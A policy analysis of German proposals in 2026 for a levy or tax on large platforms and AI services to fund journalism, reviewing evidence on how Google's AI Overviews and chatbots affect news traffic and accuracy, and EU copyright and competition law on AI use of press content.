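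Curbing power over opinion calls for rules on conduct or size, because a company can pay a levy and go on ranking the news as before. Lawmakers could require platforms to disclose how they select content, make reliable journalism easier to find, or limit how much of the public's attention one company may control. The states can do much of this in their own treaty. In October, Schweitzer had said as chair of the commission that he wanted to "develop the rules for our social debates in Europe and Germany ourselves", according to heise online. The commission's plans at the time included action against fake accounts, social bots and undisclosed payment for posts or clicks.

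The states thus had the most power over the problem a levy would do least to solve, while they depended largely on the federal parliament to address unpaid use and low tax.

A levy could pay for more journalism, whatever is causing its decline. That was Schweitzer's stated aim, and it is reasonable, but it makes the case for a levy depend less on AI than his interview suggested. A district that loses its only newspaper is just as poorly informed whether the cause is delivery costs or AI answers.

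### No rate, and a deadline for a proposal

Schweitzer did not name a rate. He said the premiers should first discuss the appropriate amount among themselves, and that he would talk to his colleagues about the levy and how it would work. The osna.fm report does not mention him saying what the levy would apply to, who would collect it or which media would receive the money.

Schweitzer asked for speed and warned that time was running out for media providers, but his deadline was for the premiers' conference to produce a proposal within 2026. Others had already asked for faster action. Weimer had wanted the law itself in 2026, and in December the Bundesrat, in which the same premiers' governments sit, had asked for a federal bill "promptly".

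Schweitzer also said the levy was a matter of democracy and media freedom, and "not primarily" a tool for strengthening Europe's position in tariff or trade disputes. In April 2025, however, Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, had proposed a digital tax in response to President Trump's tariffs and wanted to use it as leverage in the negotiations, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Digitalminister Mehring* (2025).

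These purposes conflict because a government that uses a tax as leverage should be willing to drop it in return for lower tariffs, while a levy that funds local newsrooms has to last. A publisher can hardly hire reporters with money that may disappear in the next trade deal. Schweitzer left some room for both purposes by saying "primarily". US officials might not have given his reasons much weight, because he had described the companies he wanted to charge as mostly American or Chinese.

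### Liminski's model: treat platforms like large broadcasters

Liminski argued that anyone with great influence over the public must help secure media diversity, as the large private broadcasters RTL and ProSiebenSat.1 already do. These broadcasters may not expand their reach without limit, and they must finance independent regional programmes. osna.fm's *Germany Proposes Digital Levy on U.S. and China Tech Giants* reports that he wanted to apply the same principles to platforms such as Google and Meta. They would either face structural limits or pay a levy based on their reach, which would help finance other media.

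The broadcasting rules he had in mind are part of media concentration law, which the states wrote to stop any one company from dominating public opinion. Under the Media State Treaty, a company is presumed to have dominant power over opinion if its channels attract 30 per cent of all television viewing over a year. It then can't get a licence for another channel, and the regulators propose remedies, such as selling holdings or giving airtime to independent producers. In 2024 RTL's channels had 21.5 per cent of viewing and ProSiebenSat.1's had 14.2 per cent, both below the limit. A separate rule requires the two national general-interest channels with the largest audiences to carry regional programmes. The broadcasters pay for these programmes, but independent editorial teams make them.

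This is a better justification for Liminski's levy than the complaint that platforms pay nothing. It treats the levy as a duty that comes with influence, for which German law has a precedent, and nobody has to prove that a particular company used a particular article. It also addresses the grievance about power over opinion. The states make the law in that area, but whether they could impose such a levy themselves is a separate legal question.

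The comparison with television is weaker because platforms have no obvious common measure. Every minute of television viewing counts toward one total, and each broadcaster has a share of it. For platforms, lawmakers would have to decide how a ten-second search compares with an hour of videos, and whether an AI answer counts for more than a list of links because people get their information from it directly. They could count users instead of minutes, but then someone who opens an app once a month would count as much as someone who spends every evening on it.

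The regional programmes also put independent journalism in front of the large broadcaster's own audience, which a levy wouldn't do. A local newspaper that received money from Google would still appear wherever Google ranked it, and readers might still stop at the AI answer above it. Structural limits could go further. *Marktmacht von Big Tech begrenzen* (2026), in the trade union magazine Menschen Machen Medien, reported in September that the states' later draft of the Digital Media State Treaty, Part 2, could force platforms to open their advertising sales or content distribution to third parties.

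osna.fm doesn't report who would choose between the limits and the levy. If the platforms chose, the levy would in effect be the price of staying large, and a profitable company would probably pay it. If a regulator chose, it could save the levy for cases in which it saw no workable way to limit a platform's power.

Liminski wanted the law itself to specify who would benefit and how the money would reach them. This would address a legal objection that helped stop the federal press subsidy in 2021, but the harder task of writing the criteria would remain.

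He said that platforms had for years taken advertising from traditional media and exploited their journalism, and that services such as Google's AI Overviews now also turned other people's copyrighted material into competing products. He was objecting to unpaid use, although his remedy depended on reach. He continued to support Weimer's plan for a digital tax, which he said would take political courage because Trump had threatened tariffs against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies.

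### The SPD's tax

On the same Monday, the SPD presidium, the party's inner leadership, adopted a five-page decision on media policy, *Demokratie braucht eine ausgewogene Kommunikation auch durch unabhängige Medien und Qualitätsjournalismus* (2026). Parts of it are so close to Schweitzer's interview, even in translation, that the two probably share a draft. Both warn that citizens struggle to tell carefully produced information from false reports, and both describe the effect on the political climate and the "space" for public debate in nearly the same words.

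The presidium welcomed the coalition agreement's promise to examine "a tax" on large online platforms that use media content, and said it wanted to put this into practice. The agreement had used the broader word *Abgabe*, but the presidium wrote *Steuer*, which specifically means a tax. Its only explanation was that a charge in the form of a tax could also help to finance editorial media.

The Bundesrat had also wanted the money to reach the media, but had preferred a special levy. According to heise online's *Bundesrat demands digital levy*, the idea behind its resolution was financial compensation between those who profit from large reach and those who create journalism. A special levy suits this idea better than a tax because its proceeds don't go into the general budget. Within six weeks, Social Democrats in the state governments and in the party leadership had thus been presented with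 different legal forms.

The tax would apply only to online platforms and search engines with "considerable reach". The presidium did not specify a user threshold, a rate or a tax base. It wanted the money to support media in Germany and secure their diversity, above all local and regional coverage throughout the country. Elsewhere in the decision, it suggested using a digital tax to pay for a cut in value-added tax for the press.

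A cut in value-added tax could use up much of the levy's proceeds. The coalition's negotiators had estimated that a zero rate for newspapers and magazines would cost €700 million a year. At Weimer's rate of 10 per cent, covering that alone would take €7 billion of taxable revenue. Such a cut also helps publishers in proportion to their sales, so a large national magazine would gain more than a small local paper, and a free news site would gain nothing.

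Another of the presidium's ideas suits local journalism better. It wanted politicians to seriously consider public funding for qualified journalists' jobs at local and regional media, print or online. The model was Luxembourg, where press aid depends partly on how many professional journalists a publisher employs. A count of journalists is fairly easy to check and gives officials little influence over what they write. But the presidium also wanted "quality criteria", which raise the question of who would judge quality. It noted that attempts to support media companies, such as help with newspaper delivery, had already failed three times.

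The SPD decision addressed the grievances from Schweitzer's interview separately. For unpaid use, the presidium wanted to change copyright law so that authors would in principle allow AI systems access to their work but keep the right to appropriate payment. It also wanted to make it easier for authors to enforce their rights. The newspaper publishers' association, the BDZV, insisted on the right to decide about use, which includes the right to refuse. The presidium's approach would instead make access the norm and leave the price to be disputed.

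To address power over opinion, the presidium proposed that platforms should have to disclose the main criteria by which they select and present content, and should not be allowed to discriminate, at least not without clear labelling. It also wanted AI tools to be subject to the transparency rules and the usual journalistic duties of care, because users see no difference between information from a newsroom and information from an AI system.

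### Who would pay

None of the three proposals included a rate, but they differed in other ways:

| | Schweitzer, 24 January | Liminski, 26 January | SPD presidium, 26 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Large US and Chinese technology companies | Platforms such as Google and Meta | Online platforms and search engines with considerable reach |
| Basis of the charge | Open | Reach | Open; reach only determines who is liable |
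| Legal form | Open | A duty modelled on media concentration law, as an alternative to structural limits | Tax |
| Use of the money | Protecting media diversity; recipients open | Other media, with recipients and distribution set out in law | Media in Germany, especially local and regional; possibly a cut in value-added tax |

Liminski proposed using reach to set the amount of the levy, while the presidium proposed using it to decide which companies would be liable. Suppose a social network and a chatbot each have 20 million users in Germany, and the social network earns €2 billion there from advertising while the chatbot carries none. If the law covered both and measured reach by the number of users, Liminski's levy would charge them the same amount. Under the presidium's plan, both might be large enough to be liable, but their bills would depend on the tax base, which the presidium had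 not chosen. A 10 per cent tax on advertising revenue, for example, would cost the social network €200 million and the chatbot nothing.

As with the plans of 2025, Google would very likely pay under both of Monday's proposals, but it is unclear whether a company that offers only a chatbot would, even though Schweitzer had begun with AI systems. Liminski's principle would cover such a company if enough people used its chatbot for information, but he named only Google and Meta. The presidium mentioned AI tools in its passage on transparency, but its tax clause covers only platforms and search engines.

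## Do AI answers take readers and revenue from journalism? The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Schweitzer's case rested on the claims that AI answers undermine the business of private media and that people find it harder to tell reliable information from misinformation. The first claim is partly right. When Google puts an AI answer on a results page, other websites lose roughly 40 per cent of the clicks they would have received from that search. German news sites seem to have lost much less than that overall, because most searches produce no AI answer and Google shows them less often for breaking news. Publishers were also losing print readers and advertising long before AI answers appeared. On the second claim, chatbots make many mistakes about the news, but it is much less clear that these mistakes have left the German public worse informed.

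### What an AI answer does to clicks

The Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, published an early and widely reported study in July 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same data, describes how the study tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults, with their consent, during March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18 per cent of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in only 1 per cent of visits.

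This does not prove that the AI Overviews caused the difference. Google tends to show them for long queries and for questions, and somebody who only wants to know how many grams are in an ounce might not have clicked on a link anyway. The Pew researchers adjusted for the length and wording of the query and for each person's habits. They estimated that the odds of a click were still nearly half lower when a short query produced an AI Overview, with a smaller gap for long queries. But they could not adjust for everything, and they made no causal claim. They also collected the results pages in April, weeks after the searches, so they probably misjudged whether some people had seen an AI Overview. Google complained of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

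*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment that largely avoids the first problem. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. Participants were randomly assigned to groups. One group of 396 saw Google as usual. For another group of 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95 per cent of both groups said they had noticed no change or were not sure.

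When Google had an AI Overview to show, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people for whom the extension hid it. That is a reduction of 38 per cent, or 39.8 per cent in a revised version of June 2026. Searches led to no outside website 72 per cent of the time with the AI Overview and 54 per cent of the time without it. When Google had no AI Overview to show, the two groups behaved almost identically, which suggests that the extension had no other effect on them.

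These figures include clicks on the sources cited in the AI Overview, so those clicks did not make up for the loss. Agarwal and Sen put them at about 8 per cent of all clicks.

The effect came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the top of the page. Hiding these overviews raised clicks by 88 per cent, while hiding those further down made no difference. Moving AI answers down the page might therefore protect publishers, but the experiment can't confirm this because Google chooses the position and may put an answer lower when it expects people to want a website.

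The 40 per cent applies only to searches with an AI Overview, which made up about 41 per cent of the total in the revised version. Across all searches, people in the ordinary Google group clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.53 times per search. Without AI Overviews, they would have made about 0.25 more clicks per search on that 41 per cent, raising the overall average to about 0.63. AI Overviews thus reduced clicks from Google to outside websites by around 16 per cent.

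The participants were paid volunteers in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the size of the effect might well differ on German phones. The experiment also counted clicks to all websites, not just news sites. Still, random assignment makes it hard to explain the loss by anything other than the AI Overviews, and I expect them to reduce clicks elsewhere too.

### How much of the loss falls on German news sites

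Google has shown AI Overviews in Germany since May 2025. SISTRIX, a company that sells search data to website owners, analysed over 100 million search terms. Its *AI Overviews in Germany* reports that the overviews appear for about 20 per cent of search terms, and that this share had stopped growing. On average, 57 per cent of searches led to a click on an unpaid result, compared with 33 per cent of searches with an AI Overview. SISTRIX estimated the total loss at 265 million clicks a month, or 6.6 per cent of all unpaid clicks from Google in Germany.

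News and media sites lost 7.4 per cent of their clicks, slightly more than the 6.6 per cent for all clicks. SISTRIX still calls the news figure well below average, presumably because it is comparing news with other categories of website. Parenting sites lost over 24 per cent and some specialised health portals around 30 per cent, while recipe sites lost about 1 per cent.

SISTRIX compared searches that produce an AI Overview with average searches, so its estimate has the same weakness as Pew's raw figures. If people making those searches click less anyway, the true loss is smaller than estimated. The estimate also leaves out readers who have switched from Google to a chatbot.

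Google's policy partly shields news sites from losing readers to AI Overviews. Google switches the Overviews off for some news queries, especially about breaking news, and shows a row of news articles instead, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report. It still shows Overviews for broader questions related to the news. A local paper is therefore more likely to lose readers for its guide to claiming a care allowance than for its report on last night's council vote. Google could change this policy whenever it trusted its AI more.

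The websites that lost the most clicks in Germany were Wikipedia, the medical site DocCheck, the health insurer AOK, the motoring club ADAC and the dictionary publisher Pons, none of which is a newspaper. A levy meant to compensate websites for clicks lost to AI answers would have to give much of the money to organisations that hardly anyone in the German debate has proposed to support.

Wikipedia also allows a rough check on SISTRIX's method. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in other languages, which the American launch of AI Overviews should not have affected. It found that AI Overviews reduced visits from search engines by about 5 per cent, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). SISTRIX's figure for Wikipedia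 in Germany was 5.6 per cent. The estimates cover different countries and use different methods, so the match may be partly luck, but it makes a single-digit overall loss more believable. Google disputes Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's measure of search visits.

Publishers themselves report far larger losses. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the British competition authority that click rates had fallen by as much as 89 per cent (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure was the worst case, and DMG Media was asking a regulator to act against Google, so it is weak evidence of the loss to a whole newspaper.

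### Google's reply

Google's main defence is that the remaining clicks are worth more. Liz Reid, a vice-president responsible for Google's search products, called them "higher-quality clicks" in 2025 and argued that these visitors stay longer and are more willing to buy something, according to PPC Land. This could be true if AI answers mostly satisfy people who would have glanced at an article and left, since publishers would then mostly lose visits that were worth very little.

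In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested whether AI Overviews mainly removed worthless visits. If so, people who saw the overviews should have gone straight back to the results page less often, left websites within ten seconds less often, and stayed longer. Agarwal and Sen found none of these improvements. People also didn't search more often when Google showed AI Overviews, so extra searches didn't make up for fewer clicks per search.

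The experiment did not measure purchases, subscriptions or advertising revenue, so Google could still be right about those. According to Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026), Google has also argued that links inside an AI Overview attract more clicks than they would outside it. Even if so, this applies only to the few websites that Google cites, and the websites on the page could still lose clicks overall.

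According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google also says it shows AI Overviews only when they add something to an ordinary search. In the experiment, people with and without them were equally satisfied with Google and found information equally easily. Radsch, who works on media policy at the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, concluded in *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) that AI Overviews give users nothing. I think that goes too far. The participants rated their searches in general, after two weeks in which hardly any had noticed a change, and such ratings could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search.

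Google could settle most of this question by hiding AI Overviews from a random sample of German users for several months and publishing how many visits each news site received from users with and without them. Publishers would also have to report what those visitors did next, especially whether they subscribed.

A cheaper test is possible in France, where Google launched AI Overviews only on 22 July 2026. *AI Overviews in Frankreich halbieren die Klicks mancher Websites* (Dobler, 2026) reports that some websites there have since lost half their clicks. Researchers could compare French news sites before and after the launch with German ones, which had already had AI Overviews for more than a year. The comparison would work only if Google changed nothing else in France at about the same time.

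### From lost visits to lost revenue

When a news site loses clicks, its revenue doesn't necessarily fall by the same percentage. Suppose a regional news site appears in Google's results 5 million times a month and its click rate falls by 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, although the 40 per cent fall is close to the experimental result.

| Per month | Without AI answers | With AI answers |
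|---|---|---|
| Appearances below an AI answer | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Click rate on those 1,000,000 appearances | 10% | 6% |
| Click rate on the other 4,000,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Visits from search | 500,000 | 460,000 |
| Page views, at 2.5 per visit | 1,250,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Advertising revenue, at €15 per 1,000 page views | €18,750 | €17,250 |

The site loses €1,500 a month, or 8 per cent of the advertising revenue it earns from search visitors. If half of its visits come from search and the other half earn as much, it loses 4 per cent of its total online advertising revenue.

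Lost subscriptions could matter more. Suppose one in every 2,000 of the lost visitors would have subscribed at €10 a month. The site then misses out on 20 new subscribers every month. After a year, ignoring cancellations, it has 240 fewer subscribers and €2,400 less in monthly revenue. That is more than the lost advertising, and the gap keeps growing at first. A study that counts only clicks or lasts only two weeks can't show this.

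Figures from earlier studies allow a rough estimate for real German newspapers. The magazine publishers' association estimated that about half of all visits to publishers' sites come from Google's lists of links. If so, losing 7.4 per cent of those visits would reduce total visits by just under 4 per cent. Niederprüm and colleagues put digital business at about 12 per cent of newspaper publishers' revenue in 2020, so even if all of it rose and fell with visits, publishers would lose less than half a per cent of their total revenue.

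This estimate probably understates the problem today. The digital share has very likely grown since 2020, and some publishers depend on Google for far more than half of their visits. A publisher with no printed edition bears the full loss. For the others, digital subscriptions are supposed to replace print revenue eventually, so a drop in new readers does more damage than this year's accounts show. But the estimate would have to be too low by a large factor for AI Overviews to be the main reason German newspapers are short of money.

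### Losses with other causes

Much of the decline came before AI answers. Newspaper circulation in Germany was falling years before Google introduced AI Overviews there. Advertisers had also been moving their budgets to Google and Meta, which offered larger audiences and more precise targeting. If Google removed its AI answers, publishers would recover some visits, but the advertisers would stay with Google and Meta.

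AI answers make that older imbalance somewhat worse. In their experiment, Agarwal and Sen found that outside websites lost visitors, but they found no change in clicks on the advertisements on Google's own results pages, though they measured advertising clicks less precisely.

Even within search, AI Overviews are not the only cause. Ahrefs, which like SISTRIX sells search data, studied 300,000 search terms and reported that AI Overviews now reduce the click rate of the top result by 58 per cent. In the study's underlying figures, as given by Stan Ventures, the top result's average click rate for search terms with an AI Overview fell from 7.3 per cent in December 2023 to 1.6 per cent in December 2025. For similar terms without one, it also fell, from 7.6 to 3.9 per cent.

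The click rate fell by about half even where Google showed no AI Overview. If the rate for the group with AI Overviews had fallen only that much, it would have been about 3.7 per cent. It was 1.6 per cent, which is lower by roughly the 58 per cent Ahrefs reports. More advertisements, other boxes above the results, or a change in what people search for might explain the fall where there was no AI Overview.

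Visits to publishers from Google search fell by a third in 2025, and publishers expected a further fall of 43 per cent within three years, according to AI News Dashboard's summary of the Reuters Institute's survey of 280 news executives. AI Overviews reduced websites' Google clicks by about 16 per cent in the American experiment and about 7 per cent in SISTRIX's German estimate. Unless the effect on news sites is much larger than this, something else must explain a good part of the fall.

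### People who ask a chatbot instead

Publishers also worry that readers will skip search engines altogether. The Reuters Institute found that 10 per cent of people across the markets it surveyed used AI chatbots for news each week in 2026, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Weekly use was 17 per cent among the youngest respondents and 5 per cent among the oldest. Only 1 per cent of all respondents called chatbots their main source of news.

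Germans are less likely than average to get news from AI chatbots. Five per cent of German internet users do so, compared with 36 per cent who get news from social media, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026), which reports the German results of the same survey. With so few people using them for news, chatbots can't have taken much of the German news audience by January 2026, when Schweitzer gave his interview.

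Some people who use chatbots for news still read newspapers. Across all markets, 18 per cent of the keenest news consumers used chatbots for news, compared with 7 per cent of people who look at the news once a day. The most common use was asking a follow-up question. Readers who ask a chatbot to explain an article have often already seen it, though the chatbot may replace the background piece they would have opened next.

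In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about it, 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 per cent from search engines. Only 9 per cent used chatbots for news, however, so more than four in ten of those users claimed to click often. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a lower figure of one in four for ChatGPT users. Both figures are self-reported. Pew recorded what people did and found that they clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about one in a hundred visits, so it would be unwise to rely on the surveys.

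The case that chatbots may hurt publishers in the next few years is much stronger than the case that they caused past losses. Use of chatbots for news grew by almost half in one year, and the heaviest users are the people publishers need as future subscribers. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people assigned to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, clicked through to outside websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for ordinary Google. But many of those assigned to AI Mode dropped out or found ways to avoid it, so the true effect is uncertain.

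### Errors in AI answers about the news

Schweitzer also warned that citizens struggle to recognise reliable information. The largest relevant study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, including Germany's ARD, ZDF and Deutsche Welle, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They then rated 2,709 answers.

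The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common problem, found in 31 per cent, was poor sourcing, such as citing no source or citing one that did not support the claim. They found significant errors of fact or quotation in 20 per cent and a serious lack of context in 14 per cent. For a reader who wants to know whether an answer is true, the 20 per cent figure is more relevant than the 45 per cent, and it is still high. Google's Gemini did far worse than the rest, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

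Some kinds of question caused far more problems than others. Leaving aside problems with sources, the journalists found significant problems in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47 per cent of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, a number that kept changing. Gemini answered one question about Elon Musk by presenting a satirical Radio France segment as fact. Such mistakes can harm the broadcaster as well as the reader. In a separate BBC survey, 42 per cent of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

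One reason to discount the results somewhat is that the raters worked for organisations that compete with AI answers and want more control over how AI companies use their work. The raters also told the chatbots to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. Ordinary users seldom do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. They did not rate ordinary news articles in the same way, so nobody knows how many of those would have had a "significant issue" too.

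The study is also old by the standards of AI, and the companies have released much more capable models since. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen to 37 per cent, from 51 per cent in its first study, published in February 2025. No one seems to have repeated the full study since. The EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures at a United Nations meeting in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

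Newer, narrower tests suggest that the problem has changed but not disappeared. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, August 2026) described chatbots that got their facts right but lent some credibility to conspiracy theories because they failed on context and judgement. A month later, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found that AI systems were passing on content from sanctioned Russian state media, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Readers may find such failures harder to spot than a factual error such as a wrong date.

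These studies all tested AI answers, but Schweitzer's claim was about citizens. Errors mislead many people only if many people see the answers and believe them. Just over a third of British adults told the BBC that they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. But in the Reuters Institute's survey, only 20 per cent of people trusted news from chatbots, rising to 44 per cent among those who used them. Few people in Germany ask chatbots about the news, and general trust in the news there held steady at 46 per cent in 2026. Many more Germans see Google's AI Overviews, which the broadcasters did not test.

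## Paying for the use itself: copyright and competition law (2025 and 2026)

EU law already gives publishers some ways to seek payment from AI companies that use their journalism. A publisher can object to the use of its articles for AI training. It may also have a claim when a chatbot reproduces an article's wording or gets round a paywall, but probably not when the chatbot only repeats the facts. A publisher that blocks Google's crawler to keep its articles out of AI answers also risks losing its place in Google's search results.

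### Training and the opt-out

Developers have to copy text to train a model, and copying normally requires permission. The text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lifts that requirement unless the publisher has opted out. The directive, as quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. That sounds a lot like training a language model, but the EU wrote the definition three years before ChatGPT appeared. Lawyers have argued since then about whether it covers such training.

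The exception covers only works that the developer can lawfully access, which rules out pirate sites, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EuGH-Gutachten*. For anything published online, German law also requires the publisher's opt-out to be machine-readable. Many publishers use robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers may fetch. It works only if the crawler follows it, and it can't remove an article from an already trained model.

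In the Rundfunkkommission's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Urheberrecht* (2025), the states complained that rightholders did not know whether they had to opt out, or what form of opt-out AI companies had to recognise. Some companies also disguised their crawlers or the purpose of their visits. A publisher often can't find out whether a company has used its articles, let alone prove it.

The main German judgment on AI training concerns song lyrics. GEMA, the collecting society for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine songs after finding that ChatGPT reproduced lyrics, sometimes exactly, when given simple requests, such as for the chorus of the hit "Atemlos". On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled almost entirely in GEMA's favour, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025).

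The judges reasoned that the model must contain the lyrics because a simple prompt could retrieve them, and that this made the model itself a copy. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* explains that it made no difference that the model stored the lyrics as probabilities rather than readable text. The judges accepted that the exception covers preparing training data, such as converting web pages into machine-readable text, but held that it does not cover the training that follows, in which the model memorises works. They also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, because users had needed only simple prompts to get them.

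The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose how it had used them and the revenue it had earned from them, and pay damages, with the amount to be decided in later proceedings. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. On 31 July 2026 GEMA won a similar case against the AI music company Suno over six songs, but that judgment isn't final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de.

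A newspaper would usually find it harder to win this way. Models are most likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, such as the lyrics of a famous song, while a report on a council meeting may appear only once. At a hearing of the EU Court of Justice, a lawyer for Google conceded that nobody could completely rule out memorisation, but said there was no evidence that its model had reproduced the articles at issue, Hong reported for Courthouse News.

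### Like Company v Google

That hearing was in the first case on generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian firm, runs several advertising-funded websites, including one with free articles about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium by the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep and critics' objections, none of which was in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

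Like Company sued Google, alleging that Google infringed its press publishers' right between June 2023 and May 2024. It did not claim copyright in the articles. In spring 2025, the Hungarian court asked the EU court four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the answers that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the judges, proposed on 3 November 2026. He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles and because the press publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training. He added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training.

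That is hard to reconcile with the Munich judgment. If the EU judges take his advice and leave the training questions unanswered, the Munich appeal court will have to resolve the conflict itself or refer it to them again.

His advice on chatbots' answers matters more for Schweitzer's complaint. The Advocate General said that the press publishers' right protects how an article is expressed but not the facts in it, because its purpose is to protect a publisher's investment without creating a monopoly on news. In his view, a chatbot can infringe the right by obtaining an article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, or by reusing its form of expression so recognisably in an answer that the user no longer needs the original.

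Suppose a local paper reports that the council voted 14 to 11 to close the swimming pool, and describes a swimming teacher's last lesson there. Copyright would not restrict an AI answer that gives only the vote and the closing date, but it might restrict one that retells the lesson scene by scene in a style recognisably like the paper's.

But many readers only wanted to know about the vote. The non-infringing answer loses the paper their visits just as the infringing one would, so the test misses much of the commercial harm. Google's AI Overviews, for example, can take clicks from a publisher without copying any of its sentences.

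According to Rijo, Like Company's own example probably fails the test. A chatbot that makes things up may face less legal risk under this test than one that summarises faithfully, because it reuses less of the article.

The Advocate General did side with publishers on two points. He rejected Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles freely accessible has implicitly agreed to their use. He also said that the company that runs a chatbot is responsible for infringing uses if these are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. The judges, who have begun deliberating, are not bound by his advice but often follow such advice.

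In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, the academics Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that the press publishers' right does not cover chatbot summaries if they paraphrase and stay within the "very short extracts" that the directive exempts.

WDR, the public broadcaster for North Rhine-Westphalia, accepts that copyright does not protect information as such, so it wants the EU to create a new right. In a statement to the state parliament in April 2026, it proposed that media companies should control the extraction of information by "AI answer machines" from their text, audio and video journalism. This would close the gap, but it would give publishers some of the control over facts that the Advocate General said they should not have. Journalists also take facts from one another every day, so lawmakers would have to explain why an AI company must pay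 to report the council's vote when a rival newspaper does not have to.

### One crawler for search and AI

A publisher that can't sue over a chatbot's answer could still try to withhold its articles. The Advocate General thought this gave publishers a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately.

Schrepel (2026), who studies competition law, disputes this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He points out that the Advocate General himself noted earlier in the opinion that Google uses the same crawlers for its search engine and its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a website appears in search results. A publisher that refuses thus risks losing the search traffic that brings many of its readers, while Google can base its answers on other publishers' articles. Springer's websites lost visitors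 in 2014 when Google stopped showing snippets of their articles.

The Advocate General's reasoning is sound for the press as a whole, which no chatbot could do without. It would also apply to a local paper that is the only source on its town, except that too few people ask about any one town for the loss of that paper to matter much to Google. The problem is largely specific to companies that run both a search engine and an AI service, since a publisher can block OpenAI's crawlers and keep its place in Google's results.

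Competition law is the obvious tool against a dominant company that ties two uses together. On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google had abused its dominance by using publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode. It is examining whether Google did so without paying publishers appropriately and without letting them refuse and keep their place in Google Search. The investigation also covers the use of YouTube videos. Opening an investigation is not a finding of infringement, and the Commission had apparently still not reached a decision when the Advocate General delivered his advice eleven months later. Schrepel criticises him for not mentioning the investigation.

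France has gone further. In March 2024 its competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking promises about its negotiations with publishers. Among other complaints, the authority said Google had used publishers' articles for its chatbot Bard, Gemini's predecessor, without telling them, and had at first given them no way to object without affecting how their content appeared in other Google services.

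The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and it could order Google to let publishers keep their articles out of AI answers while staying in search. Such an order would probably help publishers more than a clearer copyright rule, but it would not set a price for using their articles. If one newspaper opted out and its competitors did not, Google could still write the answer from their articles, and the newspaper would gain neither a fee nor many extra readers. Publishers would have to opt out in large numbers, which they failed to do in 2014.

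### Proposals for a right to payment

The Broadcasting Commission took up unpaid use seven weeks before its chair, Schweitzer, called for a levy. In October 2025 it had only taken note of its officials' ideas about copyright. On 3 December it adopted several of them and asked federal and EU lawmakers to present proposals soon.

It wanted them to clarify how the text and data mining exception applies to AI training, or to write a separate rule for training. Under one version, authors would in principle allow AI companies access to their work but could reserve a right to appropriate payment when the companies trained a model on it. The SPD presidium proposed something similar in January. The Rundfunkkommission also backed the officials' idea of a statutory claim to payment, because AI companies could not realistically negotiate with every content provider.

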